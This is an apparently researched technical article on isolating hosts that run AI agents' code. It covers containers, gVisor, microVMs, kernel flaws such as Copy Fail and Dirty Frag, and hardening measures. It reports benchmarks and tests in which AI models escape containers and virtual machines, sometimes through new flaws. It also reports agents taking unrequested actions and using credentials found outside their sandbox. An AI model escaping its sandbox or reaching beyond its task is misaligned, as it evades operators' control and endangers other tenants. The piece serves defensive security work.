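# Minimal virtualisation and fast patching for hosts that run AI agents' code

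## How a sandbox separates an agent's code from the host

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model act on a computer. The model reads files, runs commands and writes programs, then uses the results to choose the next step. A sandbox is an environment that runs those programs while limiting what they can do to the host, which is the underlying physical or rented machine and its operating system. One host often carries many sandboxes, sometimes for unrelated customers, so a program that breaks out of one can reach the data in the others. Operators protect the host mainly by exposing as little of its software as they can to the sandboxed code, and by fixing known flaws before anyone exploits them.

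### Why the agent's code counts as hostile

Suppose a user gives an agent a spreadsheet and asks for an analysis. The agent writes a short Python script, installs a library or two, runs the script and reads the output. Usually nobody reviews the script first. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists other unreviewed code: shell commands that a model generates, third-party scripts that the agent retrieves as it works, and tool plugins of unknown origin.

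An agent's code can do harm by mistake. Language models sometimes invent software package names, and anyone who registers an invented name can publish malware under it. *SideKernel* (2026), a paper on a sandbox for coding agents on macOS, lists both this and prompt injection among the risks agents face. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions hidden in text it was supposed to treat as data. For example, a spreadsheet cell might contain a command that the model then carries out. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which presents a security design for healthcare agents, plans for the case where an attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent run malicious shell commands.

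An agent may also go beyond its task or look for a way round something that blocks it, though the evidence for this is more indirect. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, cites a measurement in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompts. An agent that treats a refused permission as a bug to fix may try the same things an attacker would. The survey also cites a benchmark in which capable models found and exploited container weaknesses that researchers had planted.

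The host cannot tell these cases apart, because a request to open a file or a connection carries no record of why the model made it. The practical conclusion, which Rashidi traces to the systems-security literature, is to treat the model as an untrusted component and build the guarantees into the software around it.

### A file and a packet in a container

Suppose the script saves a chart to disk and then sends a packet to a server. It needs system calls for both, because only the kernel, the core of the operating system, may drive the disk and the network card. During a system call, the processor switches to a privileged mode and runs kernel code on arguments that the script chose. A mistake in the kernel code is dangerous because the kernel controls the memory, devices and processes of the whole machine.

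A container is a group of processes on the host that share the host's kernel. The kernel uses namespaces to give them their own view of process numbers, files and network interfaces, and cgroups to cap their use of processor and memory. When the script saves its chart, the system call goes straight to the host kernel, where the filesystem code, the cache of recently used file data and the disk driver handle it in turn. The host kernel's internet-protocol code also builds the packet, its firewall code checks it and its network driver sends it.

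Operators can narrow this path with a seccomp filter, a Linux rule set that limits which system calls a process may make. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon Web Services (AWS) chose the isolation for Lambda, its service for running customers' functions, and rates the filter as a container's most important security boundary. The paper reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls, but a typical Ubuntu 15.04 installation needs 224, plus 52 kinds of ioctl, a catch-all call that carries commands to devices. A strict filter breaks programs, but loosening it enough to run them leaves most of the kernel within reach. This choice is harder for an agent than for a web server, because the operator cannot know beforehand what the agent will run.

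The filter also doesn't protect against flaws in the code that handles the calls it permits. The script needs to write files, so the filter must allow the write call, and any flaw in the filesystem code behind that call stays reachable. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on the container-management system Kubernetes, calls for stronger isolation than a standard container provides wherever agents run generated code, because a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. The runtime, the host program that starts containers, can fail too. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw in the widely used runtime runc, in which a leaked reference to a host directory let a crafted container escape into the host's filesystem.

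### The same two requests through a userspace kernel

A userspace kernel is an ordinary program that handles the sandbox's system calls in place of the host kernel. The best-known example is the Sentry, part of Google's open-source gVisor. When the script saves its chart, the Sentry intercepts the call and runs its own filesystem code. Some files exist only inside the sandbox. If the host stores the file, a helper process can pass the Sentry an open reference to it, according to gVisor's *Resource Model*, and the Sentry then makes its own write call to the host kernel. The Sentry's network code similarly builds the packet and writes it to a virtual Ethernet device, and the host kernel carries it from there.

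The host kernel still does part of the work in both cases, but under gVisor the script cannot choose the arguments of a host system call. The Sentry itself runs under a seccomp filter. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, it cannot open host files or create host sockets unless the configuration permits it. An attacker who starts from the script would normally need one flaw in the Sentry and another in the part of the host kernel that the Sentry can call. gVisor's developers note that the Sentry and the host kernel share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to work against both.

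gVisor slows an agent's code, but the delay has little effect because the agent spends much longer waiting for the language model. In the healthcare deployment described in *Caging the Agents*, gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection and slowed sequential file reads by about 20 to 40 percent, while each language model response took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds.

### The same two requests through a virtual machine

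A virtual machine gives the script a complete operating system with a real kernel. That operating system and the programs inside it are called the guest. Modern processors have features that let a guest run most of its instructions directly on the hardware while confining it to memory the host has assigned. KVM is the part of the Linux kernel that uses these features. Another host program, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), sets up the guest and supplies its virtual devices. QEMU is the general-purpose VMM on Linux, and Firecracker is a VMM with few virtual devices. *The Definitive KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes how a program such as a VMM opens /dev/kvm and then issues ioctl commands to create the machine and its virtual processors.

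Now the script saves its chart again. Its system call goes to the guest kernel, and the guest's own filesystem code handles it, so the host never receives that call. When the guest kernel writes the data to disk, its disk driver places a request in memory shared with the host. The request specifies the bytes and their position on the disk, in a format defined by virtio, a standard family of simple virtual devices. The driver then signals the device, which makes the processor leave the guest (a VM exit). KVM handles the exit in the host kernel and passes the signal to the VMM. The VMM reads the request and makes a host system call to write the bytes into a disk-image file. The host kernel's filesystem code and disk driver then carry out the write.

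The packet takes the same path, but different code handles it at the end. The guest's network code builds the packet, a virtio network device carries it to the VMM, and the VMM writes it to a TAP device, a virtual network interface inside the host kernel. The host's networking code then forwards it to the physical card.

With this arrangement, the operator no longer has to give up kernel features for safety. Agache and colleagues stress that the guest kernel can offer everything Linux has without changing the threat to the host. A script that exploits a flaw in the guest kernel gains control of the guest but still has to escape it to reach the host.

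Another kind of sandbox uses a programming language's runtime, such as Java's, to keep programs apart. AWS rejected this approach for Lambda because customers may run any Linux program, and the same objection applies to an agent with a command line.

### Three layers of host code behind a virtual machine

On Linux, the hypervisor consists of at least three bodies of code, and the consequences of a flaw depend on which one contains it.

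The outermost is the VMM process. Its device emulation, the software that imitates a disk or a network card, reads requests that the guest wrote, and a mistake in reading them can let the guest run code inside the VMM. QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code when Agache and colleagues counted, so there are many places where a mistake could occur. Because the VMM is an ordinary process, an operator can confine it with a seccomp filter and an empty filesystem, so that an attacker needs a second flaw to get any further. However, the developers of gVisor remark that the support code of virtual machines frequently runs without a sandbox.

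KVM comes next, with about 120,000 lines in the same count. It runs inside the host kernel, handles the exits, maps the guest's memory onto the host's and emulates a few devices, including the interrupt controller. A flaw in KVM can give an attacker control of the host kernel in one step. The seccomp filter on the VMM gives little protection because it filters system calls, and the guest reaches KVM through VM exits. Replacing QEMU with a smaller VMM does not shrink KVM, although the choice of features affects how much of it the guest can reach. For example, nested virtualisation, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines, exposes more of it.

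The guest normally reaches the rest of the host kernel, in particular the code that serves disks and networks, through the VMM. It controls the contents of a packet, and the VMM makes the system call. Some hosts use vhost, kernel code that processes virtio requests directly for speed, so the guest's requests reach the host kernel without passing through the VMM. Firecracker's designers chose to rely on Linux for disk access, networking and scheduling, and they concede that this means trusting a larger body of code.

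Agache and colleagues, who are engineers at AWS, cite two earlier studies to argue that the host kernel code a virtual machine still uses is safer than the code a container can reach. One found that a virtual machine causes the host to use fewer kernel functions than a program running directly on it. The other found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code paths, and the engineers add from their own experience that a VMM mostly uses those paths. This is a good argument for virtual machines but not a conclusive one, because the 3% covers only bugs that had already been found, and the engineers were judging their own design when they said which paths a VMM uses.

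gVisor's developers are of two minds on the matter. Their introduction for security researchers calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation, while their *Security Model* warns against assuming that virtualisation hardware makes a system more or less secure, because device code in the host kernel can be more complex than a simple system call. The warning seems right. What matters for any sandbox is its attack surface, meaning all the host code that sandboxed code can reach with input of its choosing, and the label on the product does not settle how large that is.

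### The threat model

We assume here that the attacker fully controls the guest, including its kernel, and wants to take over the host or reach another tenant, a customer whose sandbox runs on the same machine. In a guest-to-host escape, an attacker inside the guest uses a flaw to run code on the host or control its memory. Lambda's design is based on the same assumption about the guest. The assumption is sensible for agents because an agent often has administrator rights inside the guest, and the guest kernel has flaws like any other. Hardening inside the guest therefore does not count as protection for the host.

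Some operators need only part of this model. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products for a single operator who runs untrusted code on their own machines, and it excludes attacks by one tenant on another. A company that sells sandboxes to the public has to consider those attacks too.

The model here does not cover side channels in the processor. Programs that share a processor can sometimes infer each other's data from timing and similar traces, as in the Spectre attacks of 2018, and neither a userspace kernel nor a virtual machine reliably prevents this. Preventing it requires separate defences. For example, AWS disables hyperthreading, the sharing of one processor core between two streams of instructions, on the hosts that run Firecracker. Isolation also cannot protect anything the operator deliberately lets the sandbox access, such as a password or a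 shared folder.

### What each defence can do in principle

To escape the sandbox, an attacker needs a flaw, or a chain of flaws, that the sandboxed code can reach and the host has not yet patched. Minimal virtualisation reduces the number of flaws the code can reach, and fast patching leaves fewer of those unpatched.

Removing an interface from a VMM removes its unknown flaws along with the known ones. If a VMM contains no code for a floppy drive, for example, a guest cannot escape through a flaw in floppy-drive code. Patching, by contrast, works only on flaws that somebody has found, reported and fixed, so it cannot protect a host against a zero-day, a flaw with no published fix. For an n-day, a flaw whose fix is public but not installed everywhere, protection depends on the patch lag, the time between the publication of the fix and its running on a given host. Attackers may also study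 the published fix to find the flaw.

But some virtualisation code has to stay. A guest that saves files and sends packets needs KVM, a disk path and a network path, and a single usable flaw in any of these may be enough for the agent's code to escape to the host. Of the two defences, only patching can fix such a flaw. Removing code also takes features away from users, whereas a patch normally doesn't.

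How quickly a host can be patched depends partly on how the operator runs it. To patch Lambda's hosts, AWS shuts each one down, starts a new one from a corrected image, and then checks that the patch has reached the whole fleet. It avoids updating hosts in place because its engineers had learned that this makes the software on a large fleet diverge from machine to machine. A Lambda sandbox lasts at most 12 hours, so a host that stops taking new work is empty and ready to replace within that time. If an agent works in one sandbox for several days, its operator may have to either interrupt the work or leave a known flaw unpatched until it ends.

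## SandboxEscapeBench: how often AI models break out of containers

The threat model for the host assumes a skilled attacker inside the sandbox. The most detailed measurements so far of whether language models have that skill concern containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) presents SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark of 18 scenarios in which a model tries to escape a container and read a file on the host. The researchers work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

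### How a run works

Each run begins with a virtual machine that acts as the host. The researchers save a short text, the flag, in a file on this machine and then start a container there. Depending on the scenario, the container runs in Docker, a common tool for running containers, or in a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs them. The model types commands into a shell inside the container, usually with administrator rights there, and succeeds only if it submits the exact text of the flag. A model that breaks out is still inside the virtual machine, which a second boundary separates from the real computer, so the escape does no harm.

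The model's instructions are to escape, and they describe the job as authorised security research without naming the weakness. The model can connect to the internet but has no search tool, and nobody watches for intrusions. The first round tested nine models, with five runs per scenario and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per run, and many runs cost about a dollar.

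### Results by class of weakness

Marchand and colleagues planted one known weakness in each scenario. They sort the scenarios by layer, with four in orchestration (the software that manages containers across machines), eight in the container runtime and its settings, and six in the kernel. Sorting them by cause is more useful for defence. Eight scenarios contain only a configuration mistake, and the other ten depend on a published software flaw listed in the CVE catalogue, the public register of vulnerabilities.

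Five of the configuration mistakes expose part of the host, such as a writable system folder or the socket that controls Docker. The other three give the container a Linux capability it should not have. Linux divides an administrator's power into separate permissions called capabilities, one of which lets a program load code into the kernel. Five of the published flaws are in container software (runc, the similar CRI-O, and Kubernetes), and five are in the kernel.

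The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in an escape. The class figures are averages of the per-scenario rates that Marchand and colleagues list, and the last column is their own overall rate.

| Model | Tokens per run | Misconfiguration (5 scenarios) | Excess privilege (3) | Container software flaw (5) | Kernel flaw (5) | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5M | 100 | 100 | 0 | 24 | 52 |
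| GPT-5 | 2.5M | 100 | 93 | 0 | 20 | 49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.5M | 100 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.5M | 88 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5M | 92 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5M | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5M | 52 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5M | 56 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.5M | 36 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100M | 100 | 93 | 64 | 84 | 84 |
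| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100M | 100 | 100 | 28 | 60 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100M | 100 | 100 | 28 | 48 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100M | 100 | 73 | 24 | 64 | 64 |

The two best models of the first round, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, escaped in about half of their runs, but their success depended heavily on the type of weakness. With a configuration mistake in place, Opus 4.5 escaped every time and GPT-5 failed once in 40 runs. With a published flaw, Opus 4.5 escaped in only 12% of runs and GPT-5 in 10%, and the other seven models never did. Small models could still use the simplest configuration mistakes. Eight of the nine models escaped in every run when the container had access to Docker's control socket.

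Some accounts of the first round understate what the models did with kernel flaws. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reported that no model solved the kernel-level exploits, but GPT-5 used Dirty Pipe, a kernel flaw from 2022, in all five runs, and Opus 4.5 used it in four. AISI's March 2026 announcement, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, stated that no model solved the hardest scenarios. The research paper makes the same claim in its text, but its full results show that Opus 4.5 succeeded in two of five runs on a kernel scenario of the highest difficulty.

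An expert had rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 by how long a professional would need, from under ten minutes to between one and two hours. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 escaped in every run at levels 1 and 2, and in 41% of runs at level 3. Above level 3, the ratings are poor predictors of how hard models find a scenario. GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 escaped in 47% of runs at level 5 but in none at level 4, which consists of two Kubernetes scenarios. Five runs are also too few to estimate the escape rate for a single scenario precisely. According to the researchers' confidence intervals, the true rate could be as low as 57% after five successes out of five, and as high as 43% after five failures.

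### The second round

Four newer models changed the results within two months of publication, and Marchand and colleagues revised the paper. Claude Mythos Preview solved every scenario at least once, and the researchers declared the public benchmark saturated. They compare this 100% with the 56% success rate they report for Opus 4.5 (52% in their full table). This overstates the improvement because the first figure is a share of scenarios and the second is a share of runs. Measured by runs, the success rate rose from 52% to 84%.

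The newer models also had forty times as many tokens. In the first round, success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so part of the gain probably comes from longer attempts. Most of the gain was on published flaws, where the success rate rose from 12% for Opus 4.5 to 74% for Mythos Preview.

In all 14 of its failed runs, Mythos Preview crashed the container or the whole virtual machine while trying an exploit. The researchers count a crash as a failure because, they reason, it would attract attention in a real deployment and stop the agent. This is fair for a measure of escape, but a crashed host kernel also stops every other sandbox on the machine, so some of these failures would still be serious incidents for an operator with many customers.

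### What the scores leave out

SandboxEscapeBench measures how well a model finds and exploits a known, planted weakness. Two of its kernel scenarios run Linux versions from 2016. The scores therefore do not estimate how often a model would escape from a well-configured, up-to-date container, and Marchand and colleagues warn against reading them as the likelihood of compromise in a defended system. The benchmark also does not test new flaws or escapes from virtual machines. AISI keeps a private set of scenarios for its own tests.

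The scores may understate what the models can do. GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its tokens in 92% of its failed runs, often after requesting authorisation, so its low score reflects these early stops as well as a lack of skill. The agents were also simple, and the researchers expect that web search or better planning tools could raise the scores.

During development, the models also found four unintended ways to bypass the planned route, two of which used the default login credentials of Vagrant, the tool that created the virtual machines. The researchers then closed these routes. People who build sandboxes professionally had left them open, which suggests that an ordinary operator will leave some open too.

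### Whether a model leaves without being told to

The benchmark instructs the model to escape, but most agents are given other tasks. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) tested what Anthropic's models do when escaping would help with a task but isn't the task itself. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something useful outside, such as a credential. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), it has more than 1,700 scenarios built from 26 sandboxes, some of them full virtual machines, and each has a weakness that is easy to find.

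Recent Claude models looked or reached outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios. In 0.6 to 1.6% of scenarios, they then used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Two earlier models did so in 12.7% and 25.8%. Anthropic cautions that these are not rates for real use, because the scenarios are designed to tempt the models. The models also often suspected that they were being tested. Anthropic detected this suspicion in 67% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and cannot tell whether it made the model behave better.

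Instructions that described the sandbox and set six rules, such as a ban on reading the host's files, cut attempts to reach outside it by 68 to 96%. Operators should use such instructions because they are easy to add, but they cannot replace the sandbox's boundary. They work only while the model follows them, and an attacker who uses prompt injection is trying to make it follow other instructions.

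### What configuration and patching would have stopped

Correct configuration removes the weakness in eight of the 18 scenarios, and software updates remove it in the other ten. Together they close every planned escape route in the benchmark. Configuration is the first priority because misconfigurations take little skill to exploit. AISI notes that they also arise easily in developer tools and hastily built prototypes. Marchand and colleagues, citing OpenAI's system card for o1, report that the model found a misconfigured Docker interface on the host during one of OpenAI's security evaluations in 2024 and used it to read protected files.

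Updates protect less well against flaws in the shared kernel, because the next one will expose the host again. The second-round results also matter for patch lag, because if a model can turn most published flaws into working escapes, an operator has less time to install a fix before someone uses the flaw.

Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

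Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark* gives some idea of which scenarios such a boundary stops. Edera sells a sandbox that runs each workload in its own virtual machine on Xen, a hypervisor that does not use KVM. The company tried 14 of the 18 escape techniques on a live cluster and assessed the other four from its product's design. It reports that the product blocked 16 techniques, mitigated one and failed to stop one. A container with every Linux capability could change only its own guest kernel, and the product ignored or refused settings that would have shared the host's processes or network.

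The successful technique used a host folder that the operator had mounted in the sandbox. Edera's testers could read the host's password file and change its scheduled jobs, because isolation does not cover what an operator shares.

The comparison is still useful, though Edera has an interest in the result and oversells it. Its headline is that language models escaped Docker 18 times, but the first-round models it names solved ten of the 18 scenarios. Edera's guest kernel was also too new for the old kernel flaws to work, so the claim that a compromised guest kernel would stay contained rests mainly on the design rather than on the test. Independent comparisons are scarce. Rashidi found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark.

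### Models against virtual machines

No published run of SandboxEscapeBench measures how often models escape from a virtual machine, but in two informal tests a model has tried to escape from one. In the first, Edera gave Claude Opus 4.6 administrator rights inside its sandbox, the product's architecture documents and help with any questions. The model worked for days and examined the channels between guest and hypervisor, but did not escape.

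The second test had the opposite result. A researcher at the security company Trail of Bits asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of a QEMU/KVM virtual machine on a Linux desktop. The company's *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) counts three escapes, although the first attempt only froze the host. In that attempt, the model built its own exploit for Januscape, a KVM flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier.

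The researcher then installed every kernel update available for Debian 12, an older Linux release. The model escaped through libslirp, a library that gives the guest network access. It combined a published flaw with a second bug that the library's developers had fixed without labelling it a security problem. Debian 12 still shipped the vulnerable version, so installing the available updates did not prevent the escape.

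For the last attempt, the researcher built the newest QEMU and libslirp from source and left out the QEMU features the machine did not need. After about 12 hours, the model had a working escape that combined one flaw in QEMU, two in KVM and one in libslirp. Three of the four were zero-days when the model found them. The smaller build did help, because the model also found a memory error in QEMU's display code but could not use it on a machine running without a display.

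The test shows that a model can escape a common virtual machine, including through flaws that nobody had reported, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The researcher used one computer and had turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws, although the model's attempt to exploit this was too unreliable. The researcher also started the agent outside the virtual machine, which made cheating possible, and relied on being able to inspect the final exploit.

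Trail of Bits also ran the model against Firecracker. The model froze the host through Linux kernel flaws that already had upstream fixes, but it did not escape. The researcher considered Firecracker a much harder target and said that more time might have changed the outcome.

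## Copy Fail and Dirty Frag: kernel flaws, containers and kernel hardening

The kernel flaws in SandboxEscapeBench already had fixes when the models used them. In April and May 2026, researchers disclosed new flaws that affected almost every major Linux distribution. Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia all have the same effect. People soon tried them against containers, microVMs and hardened systems, so these defences can be compared fairly directly.

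### What the flaws let an ordinary user do

Linux keeps recently used file data in an area of memory called the page cache, so that programs don't have to wait for the disk. Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) lets an ordinary user change the cached copy of any file they can read, including files that only an administrator may edit. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, says the change is four bytes of the user's choosing. An attacker can repeat it to change more. Some programs, such as the one that switches between user accounts, always start with administrator (root) rights. A user who alters the cached copy of such a program can become root.

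The security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail on 29 April. The flaw is in the kernel code behind AF_ALG, a type of socket that gives programs access to the kernel's encryption functions. Im (2026), writing for the discoverers in *Copy Fail*, explains that the exploit works the same way every time and does not need to run its own code inside the kernel. It works on kernels from 2017 until the fix in 2026. The exploit leaves the targeted file unchanged on disk, so a scanner that checks the disk finds nothing wrong.

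Dirty Frag, which the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed on 7 May, consists of two flaws. One (CVE-2026-43284) is in the code for ESP, the part of the IPsec standard that encrypts network packets. The conditions that expose it, according to AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026), include holding CAP_NET_ADMIN, the capability for network administration, and being allowed to create user namespaces. The other (CVE-2026-43500) is in RxRPC, a protocol for network filesystems. Exploiting it requires no namespaces, according to the University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag"), and CVE-2026-43500 ("Copy Fail 2"), and CVE-2026-46300*. The SANS Internet Storm Center remarks that each flaw can be exploited on some systems where the other can't, so an exploit that carries both works on more systems.

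Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), another flaw in the ESP code, followed on 13 May. Help Net Security's *Fragnesia* quotes Kim as saying that the patch for Dirty Frag's ESP flaw "accidentally activated" the new one. By then a related flaw called DirtyDecrypt was also circulating, and the Linux distributor Red Hat counted four such flaws in roughly 14 days. Techzine's *Het regent Linux-kwetsbaarheden* reports that attackers were already using Copy Fail and Dirty Frag.

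### Why a container does not keep the damage inside

Containers on the same host share one page cache, because the namespaces that separate them do not divide it. Container software also saves space by storing identical parts of different images only once. Two containers started from the same base image therefore usually read the same files on the host, and the same cached copies of those files.

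Normally this sharing is safe, because a container that edits a shared file first receives a private copy. Copy Fail bypasses that step. Im demonstrated this with a Python library that two containers shared. The attacker's container changed the library in the cache, and a separate, hardened payments service on the same machine would load the altered version. Im also obtained a root shell on the host from an unprivileged container on Amazon's Kubernetes service.

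Companies that sell sandboxes for agents should take the shared-library case seriously because they often start every customer's sandbox from one standard image. A single altered library could then affect all the containers on a host.

In a virtual machine, the same exploit changes only the guest's page cache. It makes the attacker root in the guest, which the threat model already assumes. Im's list of effective controls includes virtual machines and gVisor, which does not share the host's page cache.

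### Declaw's test of Dirty Frag

Declaw, which sells Firecracker sandboxes for AI agents, tried Dirty Frag on both kinds of sandbox. *Dirty Frag*, a post ShivamNayak11 wrote for the company, describes two runs of the public exploit for the ESP flaw.

The tester first ran the exploit in a Docker container on a host with Linux 6.8.0, as an ordinary user and with a seccomp filter on. The user became root in under two seconds, because the filter allowed the system calls the exploit needed. The tester then read a password file, the host kernel's boot parameters and the paths where Docker stores container files.

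The tester gave the attacker an easier start in the microVM, with an unpatched guest kernel, no seccomp filter, and root rights with every capability. The exploit worked inside the guest, but from there the tester could not see the host's kernel or processes, found all the host's ports closed, and could access only virtual disks.

Declaw concludes that the deciding factor is whether the sandbox shares the host's kernel. That is right for this kind of flaw, but the container half of the test is weaker evidence than it looks. A container can normally read the kernel's boot parameters and its own storage paths without any exploit, and the password file may have been the container's own. The run therefore shows only that the exploit gained root inside a container, and Im's demonstration with Copy Fail is better evidence of what can follow. The filter also matters, because Docker's default profile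 normally stops an ordinary user from creating a user namespace, which is the usual route to the ESP flaw. A container with that profile might have resisted this version of the exploit.

The microVM half of the test confirms that an exploit for the guest kernel stays in the guest. The tester looked for the host but did not attack Firecracker or KVM, so the result doesn't measure how hard either would be to escape. Declaw chose the test and sells the product that passed it. Its conclusion is still credible because it follows from how virtual machines work, and because others can repeat the runs with the public exploit.

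### Hardening the kernel, measure by measure

Operators can also change the kernel or its settings so that attackers can reach or exploit fewer flaws. This helps on hosts that run containers and also protects the host kernel underneath virtual machines. The table shows how six common measures affect the conditions that expose each flaw.

| Measure | Copy Fail | ESP flaw in Dirty Frag, and Fragnesia | RxRPC flaw in Dirty Frag | Main cost |
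|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seccomp filter | Stops it if the filter refuses AF_ALG sockets | Usually stops them if the filter refuses new user namespaces | Stops it if the filter refuses RxRPC sockets | Programs that need a refused call fail |
| No unprivileged user namespaces | No effect | Usually stops them | No effect | Rootless containers and some browser sandboxes fail |
| No automatic module loading | Stops it unless the code is already in the kernel | Same | Same | The operator must load every needed module at startup |
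| Kernel without the unused subsystem | Stops it | Stops them | Stops it | The operator must build and update a custom kernel |
| Memory-allocator hardening | No effect | No effect | No effect | Some memory and speed |
| Control-flow integrity | No effect | No effect | No effect | Some speed |

Seccomp filters can inspect a system call's simple arguments as well as its name, so a filter can allow ordinary network sockets and refuse AF_ALG. Im recommends this and expects few workloads to need AF_ALG, though operators should first check any encryption, VPN or storage software. Docker's default filter is much looser than it could be. *BEACON* (2025), which presents a tool for generating stricter policies, repeats a widely used figure that Docker's filter blocks only 44 of more than 300 calls. That figure dates from 2017. Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted 361 calls that the profile in Docker 29.5.2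 allows unconditionally.

Several research tools generate tighter system-call filters by monitoring what a program does. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security, cites one that captured 96.4 to 99.8 percent of the system calls. An agent's next program may need a call that the tool did not record, but an operator can more easily predict which socket types the program will need. A filter that allowed only ordinary internet and local sockets would have blocked both AF_ALG and RxRPC before anyone knew about the flaws.

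A user namespace gives a process its own set of user accounts, in which it can be root while remaining an ordinary user outside. But this limited root can reach kernel code that an ordinary user cannot. The Hacker News gives the example of CVE-2026-23111, a flaw in the packet-filtering code nf_tables. A single inverted check caused the flaw, and any user who could create a namespace could reach it. Forbidding ordinary users to create user namespaces blocks the usual route to this flaw, to the ESP half of Dirty Frag and to Fragnesia. It doesn't block Copy Fail or the RxRPC flaw, and a process that already holds CAP_NET_ADMIN doesn't need the namespace.

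User namespaces can also protect the host, which makes the advice on them confusing. Tools such as rootless Podman run the whole container inside one, so that the container's root is only an ordinary user on the host. When dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026) tested Copy Fail on a setup like the one that builds software for the GNOME desktop, the kernel blocked the exploit from gaining root. But the exploit changes a file's copy in the page cache before that step and needs no privilege to do so, so other containers that share the file could still be at risk. The same author had earlier cited Copy Fail as a reason to give each build job its own virtual machine. iximiuz Labs warns that user namespaces may even make a container less secure. The safest arrangement is for the runtime to create the namespace and for the code inside to be unable to create more, but some agents need to run containers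 or browsers that create their own.

Distributions ship much of the kernel as modules, which Linux can load automatically when a program tries to use a feature they provide. An ordinary user can therefore load rarely used code into the kernel by opening an unusual type of socket. AWS's bulletin gives commands that block the modules behind Dirty Frag by name, and another that stops all module loading until the next reboot. Neither helps if the module is already loaded, and CERT/CC notes that some distributions build the Copy Fail code directly into the kernel.

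Blocking modules by name has the same weakness as patching, because the operator has to know which modules to block. The University of Cologne warned that systems which had blocked Copy Fail's module were still open to Dirty Frag. But a block can also protect against later flaws in the same subsystem that the patch does not fix. Tenable's *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)* reports that the Dirty Frag patches did not fix Fragnesia, but the module block protected against both. An operator who had removed the ESP code on 7 May therefore needed no further change on 13 May, when those relying on the patch needed a second one.

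Leaving a subsystem out of the kernel has the same effect and does not depend on a setting. OffSeq's *Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300)* lists hosts in Google's Kubernetes service as affected if they run Ubuntu and unaffected if they run Google's own Container-Optimized OS. A leaner kernel in Container-Optimized OS could explain the difference, though there could be another cause.

Another reason to remove unused code is that it can become reachable later. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes a flaw that an AI system from the security company XBOW found in networking code for IBM mainframes. Few people had examined the code because ordinary computers could not run it. Then a reorganisation of the kernel added a virtual device that let the code run on any standard PC or server, where a user with CAP_NET_ADMIN could exploit the flaw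 to become root.

However, an operator who builds a custom kernel has to rebuild and test it for every fix, which can lengthen the patch lag. This is easiest to accept on a host that runs only microVMs, because its kernel needs few features. For containers, a research system called SHARD limits the kernel code available to each application. According to the survey, SHARD stopped 90% of attacks and slowed programs by 0 to 36%.

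The last two measures make flaws harder to exploit without making them unreachable. Many kernel exploits rely on a memory error, such as using memory after the kernel has released it. Allocator hardening places objects less predictably, so an attacker has more trouble controlling what ends up in that memory. Control-flow integrity, which SHARD also uses, checks that the kernel jumps only to permitted places in its code. Both are worthwhile against memory errors, which Techzine calls the most common kind of vulnerability. But Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia are logic errors. Neither measure protects against them, because the kernel is running its own legitimate code when it writes to the wrong place.

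### What kernelCTF shows about the attacker's cost

Google has put prices on some of these measures through kernelCTF, a programme that pays researchers for working exploits against the Linux kernel. Google (2023) launched the programme's current form with a maximum reward of $133,337 per submission. Google's more detailed rules refer to Linux 6.1 and 6.6, so the amounts below may be out of date.

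Under those rules, Google pays $21,337 for an exploit against a recent long-term kernel. It adds $10,000 if the exploit succeeds in at least 90% of attempts, $20,000 if it attacks a flaw that nobody has disclosed or fixed, and another $20,000 if it works without unprivileged user namespaces. It pays $21,000 for an exploit against the Container-Optimized OS kernel, or $10,500 if the exploit uses user namespaces or io_uring, an interface for fast input and output.

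Another target runs Google's experimental hardening, including the randomised memory allocator. Google updates this target less often so that researchers can use known flaws to show how to get past the hardening. An exploit must work at least 70% of the time to qualify, which rules out attacks that depend on a lucky outcome of the randomisation.

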